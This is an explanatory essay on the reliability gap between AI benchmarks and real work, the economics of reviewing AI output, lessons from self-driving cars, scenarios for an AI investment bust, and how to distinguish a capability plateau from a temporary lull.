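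Several features of METR's tests help explain why models do better on benchmarks than at work. The tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and the human completion times come from people with little background knowledge of the job, like new hires. When METR judged the agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, performance dropped substantially. Experienced employees also know things that nobody has written down for the agent, such as which customer hates phone calls or why last year's spreadsheet has a hidden column.

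Models are improving at some of this work. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But Naam found that horizons inside OpenAI and Google are dozens of times shorter than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart did. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the pattern lasted, the delays in the table above would be far too short for real work.

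### What checking costs

Whether an unreliable tool pays depends on the price of catching its mistakes. Let V be the value of a finished task, A the cost of running the AI, p its error rate, D the damage from an error that nobody catches, R the cost of a review and F the cost of fixing an error that the reviewer finds. On average, each task then earns:

Without review: V - A - pD

With review: V - A - R - pF

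Review is worthwhile when p(D - F) is greater than R, where p is the probability of an error, D is the cost of an uncaught error, F is the cost of a correction, and R is the cost of a review. Consider a law firm that earns $100 from a routine filing and pays a paralegal $60 to prepare it. An AI system drafts the filing for $1. A review costs $30, a correction costs $60, and an uncaught error costs $2,000. Suppose that the paralegal and the reviewer never make mistakes.

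| AI error rate | Earned per filing without review | Earned per filing with review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | -$101 | $63 |
| 5% | -$1 | $66 |
| 2% | $59 | $68 |
| 1% | $79 | $68 |
| 0.1% | $97 | $69 |

The paralegal's version earns the firm $40, so the AI is worth having even at a 10% error rate. But the firm gains little from better models for a long time. Cutting errors from 10% to 2% adds less than $5 per filing, because the firm is still paying for the review. Cutting errors from 2% to 0.1% adds $29, because the firm can stop reviewing once the error rate drops below about 1.5%. A vendor could improve its product for years while customers were barely willing to pay more for it, and then find that it had become much more valuable.

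The result depends on how much the review costs and how many errors it catches. If checking a draft took as long as writing one and cost $60, the firm would earn $36 at a 5% error rate, less than it makes with the paralegal. If the reviewer missed one error in five, the firm would earn about $47. People do miss errors, especially after reading 50 correct drafts in a row. Easier checking would raise the firm's earnings. It is also one reason AI has done so well in programming and mathematics, although skill gained there may carry over only weakly to other work.

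A firm can benefit more from knowing which drafts are likely to contain errors than from having fewer errors. Suppose the model still errs on 5% of filings but can flag a fifth of its drafts as doubtful, and the flagged drafts include all the errors. The firm reviews only those drafts and earns $90 per filing. If the model instead made half as many errors but couldn't flag doubtful drafts, the firm would earn about $68 per filing.

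### Who pays for a mistake

The damage usually falls on the business that uses the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A law firm might want its AI vendor to accept the risk instead. But if the vendor charges $1 per filing and a 1% error rate causes an expected $20 of damage per filing, the vendor would have to raise its price at least twentyfold or become far more certain of its product.

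Organisations have their own reasons to keep a person involved. A manager who removes a review step gets some credit for the savings but most of the blame if a serious error gets through. Auditors and doctors sign their work, and their signatures mean little if they haven't read what they are signing. These practices can outlast the technical need for them. Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s but still carry two pilots, partly to handle the rare flight on which the automation fails.

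Some firms will make the opposite mistake and remove the checks too early, which can do serious harm. The resulting lawsuits and bad publicity would make other firms more cautious, even those whose systems no longer needed the checks.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a well-documented case of a technology that impressed people long before they could rely on it. In 2007 six driverless vehicles completed an urban course in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but neither prediction came true on time.

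The cars could already handle most streets on most days, but they had to meet a very high standard. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on their roads. Even with no deaths, a company's cars would need to drive around 240 million miles before it could be 95% confident that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A successful ten-mile demonstration provides almost no evidence about the risk of a fatal crash.

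Human supervision did not solve the problem either. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, the year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. By spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in four American urban areas. Brin's forecast was wrong by roughly eight years if the test is a service that many people use, and by longer if the test is a car that anyone can buy and send anywhere. The technology was only delayed, but the disappointment was permanent for most of the companies that tried to build it and for their investors.

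Waymo also succeeded by making the job smaller. It chose particular cities, mapped their streets in detail, and employed people to give remote advice when the software couldn't handle a situation. It ran its own fleet, so it both paid for accidents and could prevent them. AI products may well become autonomous in the same way, one narrow job at a time, starting where a single operator controls the whole process and can afford to pay for errors.

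Office work is in some ways easier to automate than driving. Most mistakes don't kill anyone, many are reversible, and a firm can automate half a job while a person does the rest. But a self-driving car's experience in Phoenix is useful for later trips there, while a system that has handled one insurer's claims reliably may fail on another's forms and exceptions. Each employer would therefore have to gather some of its own evidence that the system works.

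In many occupations, it is therefore quite likely that products able to work without supervision will arrive several years after impressive models do, and investors could easily lose patience before then. A prediction of lasting unreliability is harder to defend, because the gap between performance on tests and performance in real work would have to keep widening as fast as the models improve. The evidence for that so far is a few months of internal figures from AI companies.

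## How an AI investment bust would unfold

An investor can sell a share in seconds, but a data centre takes years to build and longer to pay for itself. AI companies have signed contracts and taken on debt on the assumption that they will grow for many more years. If investors lost patience before that growth arrived, the companies would still owe the money.

### Where the money goes

Investors buy shares in model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or lend to them. The developers spend much of that money renting compute from cloud companies. The biggest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, also have large businesses in advertising, retail or software. Smaller ones, known as neoclouds, do little except borrow money, buy AI chips and rent them out. Both buy chips from Nvidia and other chipmakers. One investor's dollar can therefore count as revenue at a cloud company and again at a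 chipmaker before anyone outside the industry has paid for an AI product.

Outside customers are paying for AI, and in growing numbers. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares.

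Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If spread evenly over five years, the payments would come to $179 billion a year. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, and at that pace it would reach an annual rate of $179 billion within three quarters. But growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, and at 10% a quarter, revenue would take more than two and a half years to reach that level.

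### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and owns a stake worth $10 billion on paper, although its cash has fallen by $3 billion. Both the sale and the investment turn out well if the developer later finds enough customers, but otherwise the chipmaker loses the developer's next order and the value of its stake at the same time.

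Suppliers have long lent money to their customers, but buying shares in them on this scale appears to be new, according to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026). *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), by two officials at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes a review of 14 circular deals since 2023. The deals provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments, or about 68 cents for each dollar of promised sales. Wu warned of a "triple whammy", reported in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026), in which trouble at a company that received the money would lower its suppliers' revenue forecasts, the value of their investments and the value of the debt.

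Dario Perkins of TS Lombard, a research firm for investors, set out the autumn's most detailed crash scenario on October 22. 董 describes it at length in Chinese in *AI崩盘终极推演*. Perkins cites research by the Bank for International Settlements, which found that more than 55% of the investment in AI companies comes from other AI companies. He also says about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1% of their customers, mostly loss-making AI start-ups that depend on venture capital.

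If that is right, investors are indirectly paying for some of what looks like ordinary sales, though the demand may still be real. A hypothetical start-up that takes $100 from customers and spends $110 on Anthropic's models is losing money, but most of that $110 came from people who wanted the product. After a bust, the start-up would have to raise its prices, and Anthropic would keep some of the business.

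### Debt, leases and depreciation

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their building from profits, but they now borrow more of the money. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

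An off-balance-sheet commitment is a promise to pay that doesn't appear among a company's reported debts. Perkins's example is Hyperion, a $30 billion data centre in Louisiana. Meta sold 80% of the project to an outside investor, and a joint venture borrowed $27 billion for it, which keeps the debt off Meta's books. Meta still bears much of the risk because it supports the loan by promising to rent the site for 20 years. The contract consists of five four-year leases, so only a small part of this obligation appears on Meta's balance sheet.

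Perkins estimates hidden liabilities of this kind at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion across the industry. The investor Ruchir Sharma, in an October *Foreign Affairs* essay translated in 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), expects leases and similar debts to add about $3 trillion over the next decade. These estimates can't be added together because they cover different companies and periods. The gap between them shows how little outsiders know about these liabilities.

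Some of the debt reaches ordinary savers. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate concentration, says in its October report *Brace for Impact* that financiers are repackaging speculative data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments. *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the institute compares this with the subprime mortgage boom before 2008. The debt is packaged in a similar way, but a typical subprime borrower had little income, while the companies behind many of the data-centre leases are among the most profitable in the world.

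Depreciation delays the effect of AI spending on reported profits. When a company buys equipment, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. Suppose a firm spends $100 billion every year on chips and depreciates them over five years. Its annual charge is $20 billion at first, then $40 billion, and reaches $100 billion in the fifth year, although its spending never rose. If the firm decides that the chips last only three years, the charge rises sooner and its profits fall, even though it has spent no extra cash.

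Companies record no depreciation on a data centre while it is under construction, and AI developers don't record the cost of many long leases until the sites open. Perkins compares this to the "teaser" rates on American mortgages in the 2000s, which started low and then jumped, and thinks AI companies' finances could look fundamentally different within 12 months once many sites open together.

### How much revenue would be enough

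A simple formula gives the revenue that would justify an investment:

annual revenue needed = capital × (1/asset life + required return) / margin

The capital is the amount spent. Dividing it by the asset life gives depreciation, the yearly cost of the equipment wearing out. The required return is what investors and lenders want each year for the use of their money. The margin is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before depreciation. The table applies the formula to $1 trillion of spending.

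| Asset life | Required return | Margin | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 60% | $500 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | 60% | about $720 billion |
| 5 years | 15% | 60% | about $580 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | 40% | $750 billion |

The formula overstates the requirement somewhat, because it includes a return on the full $1 trillion every year, even after depreciation has recovered part of it. With level payments, as on a fixed-rate mortgage, the first two figures would fall to about $440 billion and $670 billion. Buildings and power lines also last longer than chips, and if 40% of the money went on things that last 20 years, the first row would fall to $400 billion.

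Perkins says that US technology companies now spend about $1 trillion a year on AI. If they kept spending at that rate and the equipment lasted five years, they would have $5 trillion of it in use and would need $2.5 trillion of revenue a year. That figure agrees with the studies Perkins cites, which put the necessary revenue at $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion by 2030, about 14 times the current level.

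Other estimates are harder to reconcile. The consultancy Bain said in 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 and was on course to fall $800 billion short, according to Fortune (2025). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) compares the $2 trillion with $500 billion of new data centres each year, for which the formula gives only $1.25 trillion at a 60% margin. J.P. Morgan, in a figure Ramzanali quotes, estimates that $650 billion a year would justify $5 trillion of investment. If that equipment lasted five years, replacing it would cost $1 trillion a year, so the bank must be assuming that assets last much longer or counting revenue differently.

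Growing 14-fold in four years means nearly doubling every year, which Perkins considers almost impossible. But recent revenue growth is the best argument against calling AI a bubble. In March 2026, Ramzanali wrote that companies were investing trillions on the basis of tens of billions in revenue, and that Anthropic had $4 billion in revenue in 2025 and expected its first small profit no sooner than 2029. Anthropic took in more than four times that $4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and it had already made an operating profit in the second quarter. A revenue gap calculated from last year's figures is therefore poor evidence of a bubble, although one company's twelvefold growth from a small base doesn't show that an industry earning around $200 billion can keep doubling.

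### From the trigger to the building site

A bust could start with disappointing revenue, a failed bond sale, a glut of chips or a security disaster that turned governments against AI. Perkins thinks any one of several such triggers would be enough. A bust could happen even if AI spending didn't fall, because companies have already borrowed and built on the assumption that it will keep growing quickly. Suppose a firm that makes cooling systems expects its orders to rise from $10 billion to $17 billion and borrows to build the factories. If orders rise only to $11 billion, the firm may be unable to repay its loans despite having a record year.

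Even forecasters who don't predict a crash expect such a slowdown. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the IMF's October outlook assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, and still forecasts US growth of 2.3% in 2027. On Perkins's argument, the moderation in the IMF's central forecast could itself set off the crash. The hyperscalers' history gives some reason to doubt this, since they can slow down without missing a payment, though their suppliers and the neoclouds mostly can't.

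Share prices would fall first. When a developer's shares fall, the stakes that chipmakers and cloud companies hold in it lose value, which gives investors a reason to sell shares in those companies too. Hedge funds that have borrowed to buy shares must sell some when prices drop. In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value before prices partly recovered. Dow Jones reports that some hedge funds amplified the moves by reducing their borrowing, but that other markets were hardly affected.

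The bust proper would begin when lenders refused to renew loans or demanded interest rates that borrowers couldn't afford. Neoclouds would suffer early because some, such as CoreWeave, already pay very high rates and few have another business to fall back on. If a neocloud went bankrupt, its lenders would try to sell its chips, probably to a handful of buyers at a low price. That would reduce the value of the chips that other companies had pledged as collateral for their loans.

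Perkins estimates credit losses of about $125 billion to $190 billion. This assumes that about 25% of the $2.9 trillion of AI-related debt is exposed, that some 35% of the exposed part defaults between 2028 and 2030, and that lenders recover between a quarter and half of what they are owed on the defaulted debt. Shareholders lose about $20 trillion, more than 100 times as much, which is why Perkins expects something like 2001 rather than the banking crisis of 2008. The weakest assumption is that only 25% of the debt is exposed. If half of it turned out to be exposed, because guarantees failed or leases proved easy to escape, credit losses would double.

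The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and says that stress in one area is now more likely to spread. It doesn't estimate how much would be lost in a crash, and regulators who can't see all the guarantees would have trouble doing so.

Hyperscalers would probably finish data centres that were nearly ready and cancel those they hadn't started building. In October the Australian data-centre company Firmus pulled back from a planned stock market listing (Mathis, 2026, *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*). In a bust, many more companies would be unable to raise money for projects they had announced. Cancellations hit chipmakers especially hard because customers order early and order extra during a shortage, then use up what they have before buying more when demand weakens. A small fall in the use of chips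 can therefore cause a much larger fall in chip sales.

### Output and jobs

The effect on the economy depends heavily on where the equipment comes from. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so a chip that an American company imports from Taiwan adds to investment but almost nothing to US output. Jason Furman (2026), a former White House economist, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

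Perkins expects a much bigger loss, about 2% of US GDP, and says the IMF's latest outlook contains almost the same estimate. Much of the difference is timing, because another year of borrowing and building would make the fall larger. Perkins assumes that technology investment in early 2028 will be about three percentage points of GDP higher than in 2023, and that the whole increase then disappears, partly offset by lower imports. On Furman's figures, a bust at the end of 2026 would subtract well under 1% of GDP unless it also frightened people unconnected to AI.

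Cuts in consumer spending could matter more than cuts in construction. Econbrowser's *What If?* puts American households' shares and mutual funds at about $51 trillion in mid-2025, so a 26% fall, like the one after 2000, would cost them about $13 trillion. *The Economist* calculates that a crash of dot-com size would reduce household net worth by 8% and spending by 1.6% of GDP, enough to cause a recession (republished in The Nightly as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession*). Together these figures imply that households would cut spending by three to four cents for every dollar they lost.

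Perkins counts about 500,000 jobs that depend on the AI building boom and expects 800,000 by the end of 2027. Losing all of them would add about half a percentage point to unemployment. Perkins also warns that a recession could push companies to automate faster to cut costs, so AI could destroy more jobs after the crash than during the boom. That would require the models to stay cheap and available, which is likely, since a bust wouldn't erase them.

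Countries that supply the boom would be hurt more than the United States. Sharma points out that South Korea's stock market grew from $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 trillion in the summer of 2026, largely because of two memory-chip makers. Perkins thinks European economies might do comparatively well because they have had the boom's higher interest rates without much of its growth. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a longer-term effect in which Chinese AI systems become the standard across much of the world after American companies retreat.

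### Comparing the published scenarios

Economists and financial firms have published several accounts of an AI bust, and they don't all describe the same kind of event. In *Anatomy of an AI reckoning*, which the World Economic Forum published in January, Paul Donovan (2026), chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, gives a timeline but doesn't forecast share prices. In the first week, central banks lend freely to keep markets orderly, and small banks with AI clients may face runs. After two months, speculative firms close and lay off staff. After six months, other shares start to recover, and executives stop talking about AI and look for new excuses for layoffs.

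S&P Global (2025) models a much more severe shock, in which heavily indebted technology companies default. Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* compares a fall in share prices alone with one made worse by defaults. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) refers to a milder case, in which AI shares undergo a moderate correction and credit tightens. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports a forecast, rather than a scenario, from Capital Economics.

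| Source | Share prices | Output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS Lombard, in 董 | S&P 500 down 30%, technology down 40% | US GDP about 2% lower, mild recession | 800,000 lost in the US |
| S&P Global | S&P 500 down more than 50% | No US recession | More than 2.5 million lost in the US |
| Oliver Wyman | Fall like the early 2000s, about $33 trillion lost | Possibly a significant recession | No estimate |
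| IMF | Moderate fall in AI shares | Global growth reduced by 0.4% | No estimate |
| Capital Economics, in Ma | S&P 500 17% below its October peak by the end of 2027 | AI investment falls in 2028 and drags on GDP | No estimate |
| Donovan | Sharp fall, no figure | US growth may dip at first | Losses mostly in technology |

S&P Global's results are hard to believe together. A loss of 2.5 million jobs would be more than 1.5% of US employment, and in recent decades the US has lost that share of its jobs only in and around recessions. If *The Economist*'s calculation is even roughly right, halving the stock market would cause a recession just by reducing consumer spending. TS Lombard's numbers are more consistent. Technology makes up about 40% of the US stock market, so a 40% fall in technology shares and a 20% fall in other shares would lower the whole market by 28%, close to the 30% in the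 scenario.

Rich households own most shares, and Donovan argues that this would limit the damage to consumption compared with a housing crash. Ramzanali draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that consumer spending now depends on those households more than before. Wealthy people do cut their spending by less for each dollar they lose, but their losses could be enormous, and *The Economist*'s estimate suggests that the size of the loss would matter more.

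Most of the milder scenarios also rely on central banks. Perkins assumes that the Federal Reserve has plenty of room to cut interest rates, which would help poorer households and the housing market. Rate cuts would work well if AI companies ran short of revenue while inflation was low. But the IMF forecasts global inflation of 4.7% for 2026 after a rise in oil prices, and the Bank of England says government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. If inflation pushed up interest rates and this caused the crash, the Federal Reserve would have less freedom to cut them.

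The publishers have their own interests. TS Lombard and Capital Economics sell research to investors, and a striking scenario helps advertise it. Oliver Wyman advises banks, and its article ends by urging them to do the kind of analysis it sells. UBS manages rich people's savings, so a calm account suits its business. The Open Markets Institute wants tighter regulation. Their figures may still be right, but the assumptions behind them deserve more attention than the figures themselves. Central banks have nothing to sell, though they may be reluctant to frighten markets.

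### Why a bust needs no plateau

Cheap open-weight models can ruin an investment even as AI improves. Suppose a company charges $1 for a job that costs 40 cents to run, a 60% margin, until a rival offering an open-weight model forces the price down to 60 cents. The margin falls to a third, so justifying $1 trillion of equipment with a five-year life now takes $900 billion of revenue a year instead of $500 billion. At the lower price, the company must sell three times as many jobs. Demand may well grow that much, but customers could buy the extra jobs from the rival.

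Better chips do similar damage by making old ones obsolete. In the table of revenue requirements, cutting the equipment's life from five years to three increased the required revenue more than raising the required return from 10% to 15%. A capability plateau might even help the owners of old chips, because customers would have less reason to demand new hardware.

Leicht's point about investments that depend on opposite outcomes applies to AI products as well as data centres. *Bubble Politics* gives the example of "wrapper" companies, which build products on top of other companies' models. If the big developers earn most of AI's revenue, their models will probably absorb what the wrappers do. If the wrappers earn most of it, the models have become interchangeable goods with thin profits. Investors are paying high prices for both kinds of company, so some of them will lose money however useful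 AI becomes.

Leicht acknowledges that those losses needn't cause a bust, since money could move from the losers to the winners. They would cause one if frightened lenders stopped distinguishing winners from losers. Leicht also suspects that the leading developers wouldn't suffer most, because they depend least on any particular outcome. But Perkins puts OpenAI and Anthropic among the most fragile companies, along with Oracle and the neoclouds. Perkins now has the stronger case, because Anthropic has disclosed $895 billion of commitments since Leicht wrote in 2025.

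A rise in interest rates could cause a bust even without bad news about AI. Much of an AI company's value lies in profits that investors expect years from now. A profit of $100 ten years away is worth about $46 today at a discount rate of 8%, but only about $39 at 10%. Shares valued on that profit would fall by 17%, even though the company's prospects hadn't changed. Sharma expects the bond market to end the boom this way. The US government already runs a deficit above 6% of GDP, and if investors demanded higher rates to lend to it, AI companies would have to pay more to borrow too.

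AI could also cause a crash by working too well. In February 2026 Citrini Research published a scenario, explicitly not a prediction, in which AI takes over so much office work that consumer spending collapses and the S&P 500 falls 38% from a peak in October 2026. The scenario circulated widely among traders, and City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* linked it to that week's falls. The S&P 500 did reach a high in early October, but nothing since then has resembled the rest of the scenario.

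### A quieter ending

Some investors expect the boom to cool without a bust. Mathis quotes a J.P. Morgan strategist who says markets have begun to "differentiate between players, business models and financing approaches". In this scenario, weak companies fail one at a time, stronger ones buy their data centres, and total spending levels off. Capital Economics' forecast of a 17% fall from the peak is closer to this scenario than to the 2001 bust, at least until AI investment starts falling in 2028.

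There is decent evidence of underlying demand for AI. About 30% of Americans use it less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Sharma, who predicts a crash, puts that at five times the rate for smartphones or the internet at the same stage. Technology shares also look cheaper than they did in 2000. Perkins says they trade at about 30 times annual earnings, compared with 40 a year ago and 70 to 75 at the dot-com peak.

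That comparison makes them look better than it should, because a large part of those earnings comes from selling chips and equipment to other AI companies and would shrink if the building slowed. If a chipmaker's profits halved, investors who had paid 30 times earnings would have paid 60 times the new, lower earnings. The shares are reasonably priced only if the spending continues, and that spending increasingly depends on borrowed money.

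The most plausible bust is therefore one that badly hurts shareholders, neoclouds and some suppliers without bringing down the banks. Perkins puts it in early 2028, but the evidence for any particular date is thin. A crisis on the scale of 2008 would require much larger hidden debts than Perkins assumes, or guarantees that fail when lenders need them. The information needed to judge whether either condition holds is in private contracts.

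## Telling a real plateau from a lull

Since 2022, commentators have announced at least three times that AI progress was stalling. Each time they had noticed something real, but the best models still became much more capable within about a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) roughly tracks this progress by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

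### The wall of 2022

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It described failures of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which is the technique behind today's language models. GPT-3, asked to continue a story about a thirsty person who has mixed a little grape juice into cranberry juice, wrote that the person drank it and died. In a contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a program built on explicit rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus also cited a Google paper in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

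Marcus inferred that scaling might already be reaching diminishing returns, and that trustworthy AI would need to combine neural networks with the explicit rules of ordinary software. About a year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which used the same basic approach on a larger scale. It scored 125.8 on the ECI, against 118.6 for GPT-3.5. METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at five minutes and GPT-3.5's at 36 seconds, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

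Marcus has not conceded. Marcus's *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* repeats the original concerns, and Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the original essay argued that scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. GPT-4 doesn't refute that. Most of the original essay's evidence concerned reliability, which is still a problem, but its remark about diminishing returns was about capability, and it was wrong or at least very early. Marcus was partly right about the remedy, since today's agents write and run ordinary programs as part of their work.

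### Orion, 2024

In November 2024 The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* reported trouble with OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it wasn't consistently better at programming. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* collected similar reports about Google and Anthropic. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* attributed the problem mainly to a shortage of data. Developers were struggling to find good text they hadn't already used, and anonymous OpenAI employees said training on AI-generated text had made Orion too similar to older models.

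OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.2 on the ECI, 11 points above the original GPT-4 but 5 points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. The reports were therefore right that pretraining was giving disappointing results, but many readers wrongly concluded that AI as a whole was slowing. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued at the time that one trend can slow while the industry keeps advancing through others, as happened with computer chips after 2004.

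The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 18 points in the year after the November 2024 reports of a slowdown, compared with about 11 in the year before. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, seven months before those reports. OpenAI's pretraining results also recovered in 2026, which would make the Orion episode a lull even when pretraining is considered on its own.

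### GPT-5, 2025

The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 went badly. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, and more than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring one of them back. Early test results were mixed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that the model matched competitors on difficult science questions but failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on two tests of abstract reasoning. He also noted that its gain in advanced mathematics was in line with the existing trend.

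In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that larger pretraining runs had produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, but that later runs gave diminishing returns. Companies then turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular tasks. Newport compared this to tuning a car instead of building a more powerful one. If he was right, products would improve only gradually. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* went further, declaring a plateau and calling for regulators to get involved.

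Obsolete points out that the comparison with GPT-4 was misleading, because people compared GPT-5 with competitors' models that were a few months old. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so the time horizon doubled on average every six to seven months in both periods.

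Progress on the ECI paused after the launch, then resumed. Epoch AI puts the best score at 150.0 in August, 150.3 in October, 153.1 in November and 158.6 the following March. The longest time horizon rose from a little over two hours with GPT-5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though METR's margin of error for that model was very wide. Newport was right that post-training had become more important, but it produced much larger gains than the car comparison implied. Those gains are best documented in programming and mathematics, so Newport's argument may have held up better in other fields.

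Disappointment with GPT-5 quickly reached Washington. Two days after the release, President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete links the disappointment to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, but the administration had already signalled that change in July, before GPT-5 came out.

### Why progress can look slower than it is

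Release dates can make steady progress look uneven. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it used technology that was nearly a year old, and the company already had a far more capable model. The public saw GPT-4 four months later, so several years of research looked like one leap. Competitors now release improvements almost as soon as they have them. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on the ECI has changed 17 times since February 2024, with each leader staying there for a median of about seven weeks. At the recent pace of about 16 points a year, seven weeks of progress comes to about two points, roughly the margin of error on one model's score. So each new leader can look hardly better than the last even when progress over a year is fast.

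Companies can also use technical progress to cut costs. According to Obsolete, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. GPT-5 was a group of models with software that chose which one answered, so a user who got a quick answer from a cheap model might have thought OpenAI had nothing better.

Old benchmarks hide progress once models get most of the answers right. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%. Only 33 points were left to gain after GPT-4, so GPT-5's smaller gain of 26 points removed four-fifths of the remaining errors. On SWE-Bench Verified, a harder programming benchmark, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

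Choosing new benchmarks introduces a different bias. Epoch AI compared each generation on tests that were prominent at the time, especially those the previous generation had struggled with, and found large gains for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers tend to focus on tests where models are improving, so this method could make progress look steadier than it is.

Finally, the best models may not be public. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI's pretraining chart includes one unreleased model. If companies stopped releasing their best systems, publicly visible progress could stall while progress inside the companies sped up. But a company whose research had stalled would also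 have a reason to hint at secret models, so outsiders need measurements from evaluators with inside access. Even then, the company may redact much of the evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's study.

### How much a flat half-year should change a forecast

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a plateau has begun. They would expect a half-year with almost no visible progress 90% of the time in a plateau and 30% of the time otherwise. If such a half-year occurs, Bayes' rule gives:

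P(plateau | flat) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%

The flat half-year is three times as likely in a plateau, but a plateau was unlikely to begin with, so a lull is still the more likely explanation. We can roughly check the 30% against the ECI.

| Half-year ending in mid-month | Best ECI score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 125.8 | 0.0 |
| March 2024 | 126.6 | 0.8 |
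| September 2024 | 136.4 | 9.9 |
| March 2025 | 142.3 | 5.9 |
| September 2025 | 150.0 | 7.7 |
| March 2026 | 158.6 | 8.6 |

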